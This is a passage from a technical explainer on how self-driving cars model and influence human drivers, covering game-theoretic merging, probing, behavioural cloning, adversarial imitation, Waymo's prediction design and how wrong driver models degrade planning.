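| Ego vehicle waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the ego vehicle chooses first and merges, the driver's reward is 1 for braking and −10 for holding speed, so the driver brakes. If the ego vehicle chooses first and waits, the driver holds speed. The ego vehicle's reward is therefore 3 for merging and 1 for waiting, so it merges.

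If the other driver leads instead and holds speed, the ego vehicle must either wait, for a payoff of 1, or collide. It waits, and the driver gets 3. Braking would let the ego vehicle in and give the driver only 1, so the driver holds speed.

Each vehicle's reward function is the same whether it leads or follows, and the leader goes first. If both try to lead, they reach the merge point together, and if both try to follow, they slow down unnecessarily. Even with a perfect estimate of the other driver's reward function, the self-driving car would not know whether to go.

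The ego vehicle can still calculate how sure it has to be that the driver will follow. If that probability is p, merging is worth 3p − 10(1 − p) and waiting is worth 1, so merging is the better choice when p is above about 85%. If the engineers score a collision at −100 for the ego vehicle instead of −10, the required probability rises to about 98%.

Tian and colleagues treat the driver's role, leader or follower, as a hidden state and update a belief about the role and β together. They model a follower with the noisy-rational formula, taking the ego vehicle's plan as given. They model a leader with the same formula, but score each path on the assumption that the ego vehicle will respond to it in its own best interest. A low β matters even when the role is certain. In the table, a follower with β = 1 brakes for the merging car almost every time, while one with β = 0.1 brakes only 75% of the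 time, which is not enough to justify merging.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, drop the leader and follower roles because it is unclear in much of traffic who leads. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans in which each is the best response to the other. The merge in the table has two such equilibria, one with the ego vehicle in front and one with it behind, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. Sadigh gives this as a reason to avoid equilibria, and also observes that people do not solve games in everyday tasks.

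### Do people respond as predicted?

Sadigh and colleagues tested best-response planning on ten people, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control runs, the ego vehicle's reward covered only its own driving. In the other runs, the researchers added a reward for affecting the participant in a particular way.

When the ego vehicle got an added reward for low participant speed, it moved in front of the participants, and they drove significantly slower than in the control runs. When the added reward was for the participant's position on the road, the vehicle occupied two lanes at once, and participants moved into the third. At an intersection, the researchers rewarded the vehicle for letting the participant go first. It backed up slightly, and significantly more participants went ahead. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

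The participants' speeds moved in the intended direction but did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the fitted reward exactly. The study is good evidence that a planner can influence people but weaker evidence for the fitted reward, because many other driver models would have predicted the same reactions. The IDM driver, for example, brakes when someone cuts in. The participants also had nothing to lose from a crash, and each encounter involved only one human driver.

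In a later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the same group reports that the best-response planner was more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018).

### Selfish and cooperative drivers

One person's weights will not fit everybody, and the difference that matters most at a merge is how much a driver cares about the other car. Schwarting and colleagues describe this with a measure from psychology, *social value orientation*. It is an angle θ that sets how a driver weighs their own reward r₁ against the other party's reward r₂:

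g = cos(θ) × r₁ + sin(θ) × r₂

A selfish driver has an angle of 0°, a driver who weights both rewards equally has 45°, and a pure altruist has 90°. A competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss, has −45°. Dividing the formula by cos(θ) gives r₁ + tan(θ) × r₂, so tan(θ) is equivalent to the politeness factor in MOBIL. A politeness of 1 corresponds to 45°, and competitive drivers fall outside MOBIL's range.

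In the merge above, a driver who leads gets a reward of 3 by holding speed and leaves the ego vehicle with 1. Braking swaps the two rewards, so this driver makes room only if θ is above 45°.

To estimate the angle, the software predicts the driver's path for a range of angles and gives each angle a likelihood according to how close its prediction comes to the path the driver actually took. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, with rewards they had also learned from US 101 data. They measured the improvement over a baseline in which each car treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes:

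| Model of the other drivers | Reduction in mean squared position error |
|---|---|
| Game with everyone selfish | 5% |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 18% |
| Game with a continually updated angle | 25% |

Most of the improvement comes from the angle, and little from the game. Because the errors are squared, a 25% reduction means the typical error in metres was about 13% smaller.

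In one of these merges, the driver in the main lane looked selfish at two seconds, cooperative at five seconds, when the car dropped back to open a gap, and selfish again after closing up behind the merged car. An estimate that changes this fast describes the driver's current behaviour more than a lasting trait. Part of the improvement in accuracy may come from recognising a manoeuvre that has already begun, which still helps the self-driving car but gives it less warning than knowing a lasting trait would.

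The accuracy of the estimates also depends on how much the cars affect each other, because selfish and altruistic drivers drive alike when their cars barely interact. In a simulated merge, the estimated angle was inaccurate while the cars were far apart, settled near the true value as the ego vehicle approached the end of its lane, and drifted away again afterwards.

### Probing

An ego vehicle can learn more about a driver by making a small move and observing the reaction. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) gives an example of why observation alone may not be enough. A driver stuck behind the ego vehicle has to travel at its speed, so an ego vehicle that only observes will infer that the driver wants to go that speed.

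Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built probing into the planner by adding a reward for reducing the *entropy* of its belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log b(θ)

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. With two possible hidden states, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain.

Suppose the ego vehicle gives equal probability to the other driver being attentive or distracted. If it stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before, so it learns nothing about which kind this one is. Suppose also that when it nudges towards the other lane, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. If the driver slows down, the probability of "attentive" rises to 82%, and if not, it falls to 11%. On average, the nudge reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.6. The planner weighs this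 expected gain in information against its ordinary reward for safe driving and progress. Sadigh and colleagues set the relative weights by experiment.

They tested the planner on eight people aged 21 to 26 in a simulator. In some runs the participants watched the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The ego vehicle probed their attention by nudging towards their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. Across all runs, including those with a planner that did not probe, the average estimated probability that a participant was attentive was 0.66 when the participant was attentive and 0.34 when the participant was distracted. Probing made the estimates significantly more accurate for both groups. When a participant seemed distracted, the ego vehicle held back by returning to its own lane, braking less hard or backing out of the intersection.

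To model distracted drivers, the researchers manually lowered the fitted reward's weight on avoiding collisions. But a driver looking at a phone wants to avoid a collision as much as anyone else and hasn't noticed the other car. The lower weight can reproduce the driver's failure to react, but not the sudden hard braking that may follow when the driver looks up.

Wang and colleagues linked probing to caution. Their planner takes the variance V of its belief about how aggressive the other driver is, and converts it into a *clarity* between 0 and 1:

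clarity = 1 / (1 + V)

The planner penalizes each plan for the effort of its controls and for the difference between the car's speed and its desired speed. It adds a penalty proportional to (1 − clarity), averaged over the planning horizon. It can calculate this penalty before the car moves because a Kalman filter's variance can be predicted without the future sensor readings. The predicted variance depends on where the cars will be, which affects how noisy the measurements are, and on how strongly the driver's character will influence the driver's movements there. If edging forward would make the next few measurements more informative, that plan gets a lower clarity penalty.

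The penalty also makes probing fade out by itself. Suppose the variance V starts at 1 and each probe adds 1 to the information, measured as 1/V. The first three probes raise clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.80. Eventually, another probe would increase the driving cost, in time and effort, by more than it would reduce the penalty. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra driving cost a plan accepts to gain information is at most the penalty's weight times (1 − clarity), plus any solver error.

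The same variance sets the adaptive part of the planner's safety margin, which applies to the average clearance in the worst 5% of outcomes under the planner's belief. An uncertain ego vehicle therefore has reason to probe while keeping its distance. The limit is soft, so the planner can violate it but incurs a penalty.

In 500 simulated merges, this planner collided in 1.2% of runs, compared with 3.0% for a reimplementation of Sadigh and Landolfi's probing planner with a fixed margin. In 500 crossings, the rates were 1.4% and 3.2%. Another planner from 2024, which also considers what its actions will reveal, had only one more collision than the new planner in each set and finished half a second to a second sooner. The new planner therefore seems safer than the older method, but it is unclear which of the two newer planners is better. The new planner is also still too slow for a real car.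 Its solver took 0.32 seconds in merges and 0.65 seconds in crossings, while the simulation moved in steps of 0.1 seconds.

Neither planner models how probing affects the driver's mood. Sadigh and colleagues warned in 2016 that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, and said they had not tested whether people accept being probed. Ten years later, Wang and colleagues assumed that a driver's character is fixed, so their planner still can't account for such a reaction.

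### The objection that others carry the risk

A car that counts on other drivers to yield relies partly on their braking to stay safe. They have not agreed to this, and if the driver model is wrong, they are in the collision too. Researchers in the field have raised this concern. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that game-theoretic planning was making self-driving cars more aggressive. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which uses such planning to rearrange traffic, notes that optimising the ego vehicle's reward can "implicitly manipulate" human drivers. In the 2023 probing study, the ego vehicle learns a driver's preferred speed and, if that speed is high, for instance above 23 m/s, brakes to block the driver, who then changes lanes.

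One argument for letting self-driving cars influence other drivers is that people already do this. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a driver changing lanes starts by nudging into the new lane, and the cars there slow down. A self-driving car that never relied on anyone to make room would often be stuck in dense traffic.

A more specific reply is to make the ego vehicle account for the inconvenience it causes. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* adds a term for the other driver's inconvenience to the planner's objective, and finds that a similar courtesy helps explain how people drive in recorded traffic. In the merge table, the ego vehicle had to be 85% sure that the driver would follow before merging. If it gives the driver's rewards half the weight of its own, it has to be 95% sure. With equal weight it never merges, because even a successful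 merge only transfers reward from the driver to the ego vehicle. Choosing the weight is as much an ethical decision as a technical one, and engineers make it without the affected drivers having a say.

Courtesy reduces the inconvenience to other drivers more effectively than it reduces the danger. The planner calculates another driver's costs with the same model it uses to predict that driver's response, so if the model wrongly gives a 99% probability that the driver will yield, the planner will still pull out. Choosing moves that the ego vehicle can abandon partway gives better protection. For example, a car that has crept half a metre into a junction can stop there if the other driver does not react.

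Braking to test how the driver behind will respond is harder to justify, because it reduces that driver's room to stop and the self-driving car cannot immediately restore the gap. Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of crashes involving self-driving cars in California, in which human drivers rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of cases. They add that many of these crashes happened because the self-driving car did something the driver behind did not anticipate.

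## Learning driver behaviour directly from data

Given enough recorded driving, a neural network learns to predict what a driver would do next. Engineers don't have to choose a formula for it, as they do for a rule-based model, or features, as they do for a reward-based one.

### Copying recorded drivers

The simplest way to train such a network is *behavioural cloning*, in which it learns to predict the action a driver took in a recorded situation. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues did this for highway driving in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). Their network receives 51 numbers ten times a second. Eight describe the car and its lane, including the car's speed, width, heading and distance from the lane's centre. Another 40 come from 20 simulated laser beams around the car, each measuring the distance to the first vehicle it hits and how fast that distance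 is changing. The last three indicate whether the car has crashed, left the road or started driving backwards. The network outputs one bell curve for acceleration and another for turn rate, and the simulated driver's next action is drawn at random from them.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

L = −Σ log π(a | s)

where s is a recorded situation, a is the driver's action, and π(a | s) is the probability density the network gave that action. The loss falls as the network puts more probability on what drivers really did. It contains no term for safe gaps or collisions, so the network has to pick those up from the examples.

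A learned driver model can also pick up shortcuts. Kuefler and colleagues left the car's previous action out of the inputs because networks given that input relied on it too much and drove worse. A driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is almost certainly still braking, so a network can get a low loss by repeating the last action, without learning when to start braking.

### Why small errors grow

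During training, every input comes from a real recording. To predict several seconds ahead, the network's next input has to be the car's new position, calculated from the network's own last output. If it steers slightly too far right, the next input shows the car slightly off-centre. The recordings contain fewer examples of this, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* for a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used, and here the cloned driver's own errors cause the shift.

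Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations a real driver would encounter, and has to predict T steps. It has T chances to make a first mistake, and after that it may be in unfamiliar situations and keep making mistakes for up to T steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

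T × ε × T = T²ε

At ten steps a second and an error rate of 0.1% per step, the expected number of mistakes is at most 0.1 for a one-second prediction and 10 for a ten-second one. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number would grow only from 0.01 to 0.1.

The bound is a worst case that some problems reach, but a driver who drifts and then recovers adds little cost. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the network has error rate ε in the situations its own driving leads to, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to T when u is constant.

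The DAgger algorithm trains a network on the situations its own driving leads to. The network drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and these answers are added to the training data before the process repeats. A company could do this with its own test drivers, but not with strangers in a highway recording, because nobody can ask them what they would have done from a position they were never in.

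More recent theory has both lowered and raised the bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) examined whether the quadratic penalty comes from cloning itself or from how researchers had analysed it. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a different loss can remove the dependence on the horizon, but only in settings poorly suited to continuous control, which includes steering and braking. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that recovers from disturbances by itself. Expert data that covers a wide range of situations avoids this growth. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the network commits to several actions at a time, so its errors affect its later inputs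 less often.

### Adversarial imitation

Kuefler and colleagues tackled compounding error in 2017 with *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which trains two networks against each other. One is the policy, which drives a car in a simulator. The other is a classifier. It receives pairs of situation and action, some from recordings and some from the simulator, and estimates the probability D that a pair is real. The policy's reward for each action is

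r = −log(1 − D)

An action that the classifier rates 10% likely to be real has a reward of 0.1, and one rated 90% likely has a reward of 2.3. As the policy improves, the classifier has to find subtler differences.

This helps because training includes the situations that the policy's own errors lead to. A simulated car that has drifted to the road's edge still receives a reward for every action, and a higher one once it returns to where real drivers usually drive. Cloning has no examples of this situation unless a recorded driver drifted the same way.

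The researchers trained both kinds of network on recordings from US Highway 101 and Interstate 80, then simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each. The adversarial policies collided and left the road less often than every other model except a hand-written controller based on the IDM and MOBIL. They also changed lanes about as often as human drivers. Cloning was more accurate for about the first two seconds. On straight road, the adversarial policy with a memory of past inputs kept alternating between small left and right turns.

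The collision rates are hard to interpret because the surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths and could react only by emergency braking. The IDM and MOBIL controller, which should not collide at all, crashed about as often as the adversarial policy with memory. The surrounding cars' limited ability to react probably caused many of the crashes.

A 2025 comparison avoids this problem by letting the learned policy control every car. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, researchers from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used recordings from 11 locations, including roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights. After ten seconds of simulation, the results were:

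| Measure | Cloning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Typical position error (root mean square) | 14.4 m | 13.6 m |
| Cars that collided | 10.6% | 0.65% |
| Cars that left the road | 5.9% | 0.23% |

The two models had almost the same position errors, but the cloned drivers collided 16 times as often. Measuring only the distance from the recorded paths would miss most of this difference.

The 2025 method also recovers a reward from the classifier, by requiring it to have the form

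D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here f is a learned score that replaces the reward in the noisy-rational model. Because f is a network, nobody can read off how much smoothness or distance contributes to the score. The reward from f was also negative on average, so the simulated drivers learned to leave the road immediately to stop receiving it. Adding 5 to the reward at every step fixed this.

### Predictions that depend on the ego vehicle's plan

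Many predictors take in the scene and, in a single pass, output several possible paths for each road user and a probability for each path, instead of simulating traffic step by step. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) calls predictors "passive" if they ignore what the self-driving car is about to do, and reports that these had become the popular choice in self-driving systems.

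A passive predictor averages over everything the ego vehicle might do:

P(driver's path | scene) = Σ P(ego plan | scene) × P(driver's path | ego plan, scene)

Suppose that at one kind of merge, recorded cars pull in 20% of the time and wait 80% of the time. The driver behind brakes 90% of the time when a car pulls in and 5% of the time when it waits. A passive predictor learns the average, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%, and the planner gets that figure whichever plan it is considering. If it considers merging, it therefore puts the chance that the driver won't brake at 78%, when the true figure is 10%. More data will not help, because 22% is the correct average. A single prediction for both cases can't represent yielding, which depends on whether the ego vehicle merges or waits.

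Tolstaya and colleagues, most of whom worked at Waymo, gave their prediction network the self-driving car's planned path as an input. During training, they used the path that a recorded car went on to take. They left the input blank 5% of the time so that the network could also predict without a plan. On more than 8 million pairs of cars, giving the network the plan reduced the average error from 3.49 to 3.14 metres, or 10%. That average includes pairs of cars that barely affect each other, so the benefit at a merge may be larger.

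They also measured how far a plan shifts the prediction, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D_KL = Σ P(path | plan) × log [P(path | plan) / P(path)]

In the example, merging shifts the prediction by 1.5 bits and waiting shifts it by 0.16. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.44 bits. This average serves as an *interactivity score*, which a car with limited computing power can use to decide which neighbours to predict most carefully.

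Recordings show what two drivers did, but not which of them caused the other's behaviour. People often merge because the driver behind has already started to make room. A network trained on recordings may instead learn that merging makes drivers brake, and predict that a driver will brake when that driver has no intention of doing so. The recent motion of both cars helps to separate the two cases, but only if it already shows the rear driver's willingness to yield.

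A plan that is fixed for the whole prediction is also unrealistic, because a real planner would change it if the other driver did not respond. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation* therefore simulates traffic in steps of 0.2 seconds, with every simulated driver reacting to the latest positions. The ego vehicle could also revise its plan between steps, although its path stayed fixed in the experiments. Tolstaya and colleagues had argued against this kind of simulation in 2021, because errors compound and it is hard to ensure that a limited number of samples covers all the different outcomes. The low collision rate of the adversarial drivers weakens the objection about compounding errors, but not the one about covering all the outcomes.

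### Policies with no written model of other drivers

*Reinforcement learning* can work without a predictor. The ego vehicle's policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing. It may learn not to pull out in front of a fast car, but it does not output a prediction of what that car will do.

*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a policy does better with an explicit estimate of other drivers' hidden states. The self-driving car turns left from a stop sign into traffic that does not have to stop. Its policy chooses a target speed of 0, 1 or 4.5 m/s, and receives 2 points for completing the turn, −2 for a collision and a small bonus for speed. Half of the simulated drivers are aggressive and yield 10% of the time, and the rest are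 conservative and yield 90% of the time. A second network estimates from each car's past motion whether its driver is aggressive and whether they will yield. It is trained on the correct answers, which the simulator provides.

The researchers compared five ways of combining the two networks:

| Variant | Driver traits given to the policy in training | Layers that process the scene | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
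| a | True | Separate | Separate |
| b | True | Shared | Separate |
| c | Estimated | Separate | Separate |
| d | Estimated | Shared | Separate |
| e | True | Shared | One combined loss |

All five variants used estimated traits in testing and beat plain reinforcement learning. Variant a did best, with an average completion rate 76.9% higher than the plain method's. Training on estimates worked less well because the policy learned from some wrong estimates. Sharing layers also reduced performance, probably because the policy depends on the ego vehicle's point of view, while the second network has to track relations among all the cars. The combined loss helped only slightly.

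Li and colleagues then added two predictions for every car, one with the ego vehicle present and one without. They used the squared distance between the two predicted paths as their own version of an interactivity score. An aggressive driver waiting for pedestrians gets a low score because the ego vehicle's presence doesn't change the driver's predicted path, so the ego vehicle can go. These additions raised the completion rate further.

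In another test, the researchers altered the estimates before passing them to the policy. Changing "conservative" to "aggressive" half of the time led to fewer collisions but more turns that weren't completed in time. The opposite change led to more collisions. The policy therefore depends on the estimates, so a wrong estimate in a crash log is a plausible cause of the crash. Most of the collisions in the study came from wrong estimates of drivers' hidden states or inaccurate path predictions.

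The policies that estimated traits also performed better when the researchers raised the share of aggressive drivers from 50% to 90%. But all the drivers still followed a version of the IDM, and there were still only two types. Real recordings don't come with labels for drivers' traits, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a policy against a wider range of behaviour. Their simulated drivers are aggressive, normal or cautious, and prefer gaps of one, two or three car lengths. In the adversarial tests, some also force their way into another lane when the ego vehicle comes near. The policy receives every vehicle's exact position and speed from the simulator, but no estimate of the drivers' styles.

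A hand-written rule limits what the policy can do. It calculates the gap needed to avoid a collision if the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and uses this to block unsafe actions. If it blocks the policy's first choice, a network trained without that action chooses instead. Including the one that makes the first choice, there are 11 networks. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

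| Road and method | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, plain reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Two lanes, full method | 0% | 7.1% |
| Three lanes, full method | 0% | 13.4% |

The full method is far safer than plain reinforcement learning, but the paper's closing description of it as collision-free is true only for ordinary traffic. The remaining crashes probably happen because the rule treats a neighbouring car as an obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane only once that car reaches the line between the lanes, when the gap may already be too short. Reacting earlier would require predicting which cars are about to cut in, which this design does not do. The speeds were also low for a highway. The other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the ego vehicle could not exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h).

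### Prediction in Waymo's cars

A self-driving car can use learned driver models in several ways. A separate predictor can pass its results to a planner, one model can produce both the predictions and the plan, or a single network can turn camera images directly into steering. CARIAD researchers wrote in 2025 that modular systems commonly use a separate predictor, and that this design can leave a car frozen in dense traffic.

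Waymo combines prediction and planning in one model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that interpret the scene. One merges data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. The other, a vision-language model, handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A diagram by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also shows the same decoder producing driving actions and predictions of other road users. The cars run smaller networks trained to reproduce the large model's output.

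The model resembles a single end-to-end network in that its components exchange *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that acquire their meaning during training, and the training signal passes through all the components. But it also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that engineers and other software can check.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects a pure end-to-end network because it is hard to understand how such a network makes decisions. The company adds a separate validation layer, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and can block one that risks a collision. Collision risk depends on where other people will be, but neither post specifies which predictions the layer uses. The 2025 post does list "signals for trajectory validation" among the decoder's outputs. If those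 signals include the decoder's predictions, an error in predicting one driver could affect both the planned trajectory and the check on it.

A research paper from the company gives a more detailed picture of a joint model, though not necessarily the one in its cars. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained networks to predict eight road users together, which can include the ego vehicle. The input is five seconds of everyone's movement, plus the road layout and traffic lights. The output is a sequence of small moves from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model outputs words. Each road user gets one move per half second for 11 seconds:

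P(all moves | scene) = Π P(one road user's next move | everyone's earlier moves, scene)

The model treats road users as moving independently within each half second, but lets each one respond in the next half second to what the others just did. It can therefore represent a driver who brakes after the self-driving car starts to merge.

The network is again trained by behavioural cloning. It takes the recorded earlier moves as input and learns to give a high probability to the next one. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the fixed vocabulary limits compounding error by reducing the precision of the moves the network receives. They also had far more data than the earlier studies, about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers.

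To test driving as well as prediction, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained the networks to plan the ego vehicle's motion along a given route, then ran 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the networks were trained with more computing power. Earlier studies had often found that better prediction scores did not lead to better driving, but the researchers point out that those studies compared models that differed in many ways. The result is encouraging for cloning at scale, but "failure" here mostly means driving unlike a human, and the count does not separate crashes from slow driving.

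The retrained networks output moves only for the ego vehicle. Whatever they had learned about other drivers is still in the weights, but engineers can no longer compare it with what those drivers did. Each design leaves something different open to inspection:

| Design | What engineers can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor and planner | The predictions the planner received, and whether they came true | Why the network made them |
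| Joint prediction and planning | The predictions and the plan, side by side | How far the plan depended on the predictions |
| One end-to-end network | The sensor data and the resulting steering | What the network expected other drivers to do |

A joint model computes its prediction and its plan from the same embeddings, but the plan need not follow from the prediction, so engineers may find a correct prediction logged next to a dangerous plan. They can test how much the plan depends on the model's internal estimates by altering those estimates, as Li and colleagues did. With an end-to-end network, engineers can still change the scene in a simulator and see whether the car brakes, but this doesn't tell them whether the network predicted that the other driver would yield.

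These tests need simulated traffic that reacts to the car. Traffic in a replayed recording can't, so Waymo uses simulated road users that do. Those road users are learned models too, and Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the "Critic" that grades the driving from the same foundation model. If that model overestimates how often people yield, the car may pull out too readily, and the simulated drivers may also yield too often, which would hide the error. The Critic also reviews the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive on real roads each week, where the other drivers are not simulated.

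## How planning degrades with a wrong driver model

How well the ego vehicle plans depends on what kind of error its driver model makes and whether that error changes the planner's choice. The vehicle can therefore plan badly even when the model fits recorded traffic well, and it sometimes plans well with a poor model.

### Four kinds of error

The table gives an invented example of each kind of error.

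| Error | Driving example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | The model expects the driver behind to brake at up to 3 m/s² for a merging car, but this driver never brakes harder than 1.5 m/s² | Watching this driver brake |
| Misspecified model | The model assumes that drivers see everything around them, but the ego vehicle is in this driver's blind spot | A model that includes blind spots |
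| Covariate shift | A network learned from merges with 30 metres to spare, and the ego vehicle merges with 10 | Recordings of tighter merges |
| A planner that seeks out errors | The model is right about 19 gaps out of 20, and the planner picks the twentieth because the model wrongly predicts that the driver there will yield | Checking the model on the plans the planner chooses |

More data can't correct a misspecified model. For example, a driver won't react to a self-driving car in their blind spot. If the model doesn't account for blind spots, the software may infer that the driver cares little about collisions, and will then mispredict how the same driver reacts to cars in plain view.

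A planner can cause covariate shift, as cloned drivers do. If it searches for faster merges than people make, it takes the ego vehicle into gaps that rarely appear in the recordings.

The error in the last row arises because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this error for a planner that predicts how the whole scene will develop, including other cars. Even if each plan's predicted value is correct on average, the plan with the highest predicted value will on average be worth no more than predicted, and usually less. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. For example, suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan's predicted value will be about 2.5 too high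 on average.

Qu and colleagues also bound how much the planner can lose:

value of best plan − value of chosen plan ≤ e(chosen plan) − e(best plan)

The bound holds because the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, so the chosen plan's predicted value is at least as high as the best plan's. Errors on other plans don't affect the bound, and any error that these two plans share cancels out. Suppose merging is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2. A model that overrates both by 5 still leads the planner to wait, correctly. A model that is right about waiting but overrates merging by 1.5 leads the planner to merge, even though its average error is much smaller.

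### A merge that depends on the driver's reaction

In a study completed in 2020, Swamy and colleagues compared several ways of learning to merge, first with a correct driver model and then with wrong ones. The ego vehicle starts in the middle lane of a simulated three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, so it has to move left. Another car is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The ego vehicle earns the most reward by merging ahead of this car, whose driver will slow down to make room. If it waits for the car to pass, it makes less progress.

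In an earlier task, the ego vehicle came up behind a driver to make them move over. In most wrong predictions, the driver also left the lane, so the ego vehicle still chose the right plan. The merge task was designed so that the choice of plan would depend on the prediction.

The simulated driver maximises a weighted sum of features five steps ahead, and knows the ego vehicle's plan. The researchers compared three kinds of learner:

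- The reward-based learner knew the features and how the driver plans, and had to learn only the weights. It then planned by best response.
- The black-box learner trained a neural network to predict the driver's moves from both cars' recent motion and the ego vehicle's plan. It then planned against those predictions.
- The model-free learner used reinforcement learning, without predicting the driver.

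The reward-based and black-box learners first trained on data from the driver alone on the road. With no further data, the ego vehicle could merge ahead of the other car when it planned with the reward-based model, but it waited when it planned with the black-box model. The models' predictions were very similar at this point, except in how they changed with the ego vehicle's plan. The reward-based model included a term for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down if the ego vehicle moved over. The black-box network's training data contained no reactions to other cars, so its prediction barely changed with the plan.

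The researchers then gave the network data from encounters between the two cars. In one set, the ego vehicle drove near the driver at constant speed. The driver reacted only mildly, and the network did not learn to predict the stronger reaction that a merge would cause. The reward-based learner improved with the same data.

More surprisingly, data from the ego vehicle's own driving did not help the network either. The ego vehicle started with a model in which nobody makes room, so it waited. Waiting produced more data in which the driver passed, as the model predicted. The ego vehicle never merged ahead, so it never collected data that would have shown the model was wrong.

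This loop preserves pessimistic errors in particular. If a model is too optimistic and wrongly predicts that drivers will yield, the planner pulls out and the next round of data contains the mistake, though on a real road the result may be a crash.

The network improved only when the researchers added data from a planner that had the true driver model, which no real car could have. According to the main text, the network then matched the reward-based learner, but with about ten times as much data. According to a figure caption, it still let the other car pass first on average. The model-free learner did much worse even with several orders of magnitude more data, but unlike the others, it did not receive the equations for how the cars move.

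Qu and colleagues' solution is to have other simulated drivers make the mistakes. Partly trained agents and scripted disturbances steer a simulated car into trouble, and an expert policy labels every situation with the action it would have taken. The planner's model learns about many failures this way before the planner starts to drive, then continues to learn from the planner's own driving.

Hard braking and danger tend to occur together in driving data, so a network that estimates collision risk may learn that braking makes a collision more likely, and so mislead the planner. To counter this, Qu and colleagues penalise their network whenever adding braking to a plan raises the plan's predicted risk. The penalty is a simplification, since a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

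### Drivers who break the assumptions

Up to this point, the reward-based learner had the right features and the right account of how the driver plans. Swamy and colleagues then built drivers who differ from the model:

| Simulated driver | Difference from the model |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Does not see cars outside two 45° cones |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Lane-predicting | Swerves away as soon as the ego vehicle angles slightly towards the driver's lane |
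| Side-tolerant | Minds cars alongside less than cars in the same lane |
| Gentle | Has half the assumed limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot-protective | Speeds up or slows down to keep cars out of the blind spot |
| Panicking | Has the gentle driver's limits, and stops at once if a car is less than two car lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Wants to stay in front of the ego vehicle |

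The reward-based learner did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough data, the black-box learner caught up in most cases but did not surpass the reward-based one. Some of this robustness comes from the task, because the short-sighted, gentle and panicking drivers travel more slowly and are easier to merge ahead of. When the researchers tested a model trained on the original driver against these three, the ego vehicle earned more reward than before.

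With the aggressive driver, the reward-based learner did well because it wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down more than they did. The planner looks only a few steps ahead, and merging in front of this driver is worse than waiting over those steps but better over the whole run. In a made-up example, merging has a value of −2 in the short term and +3 later, while waiting is worth 0. A planner with an accurate driver model counts only the −2, so it waits. If the model wrongly puts the short-term value at +1, the planner merges and gets a total of −2 + 3 = 1.

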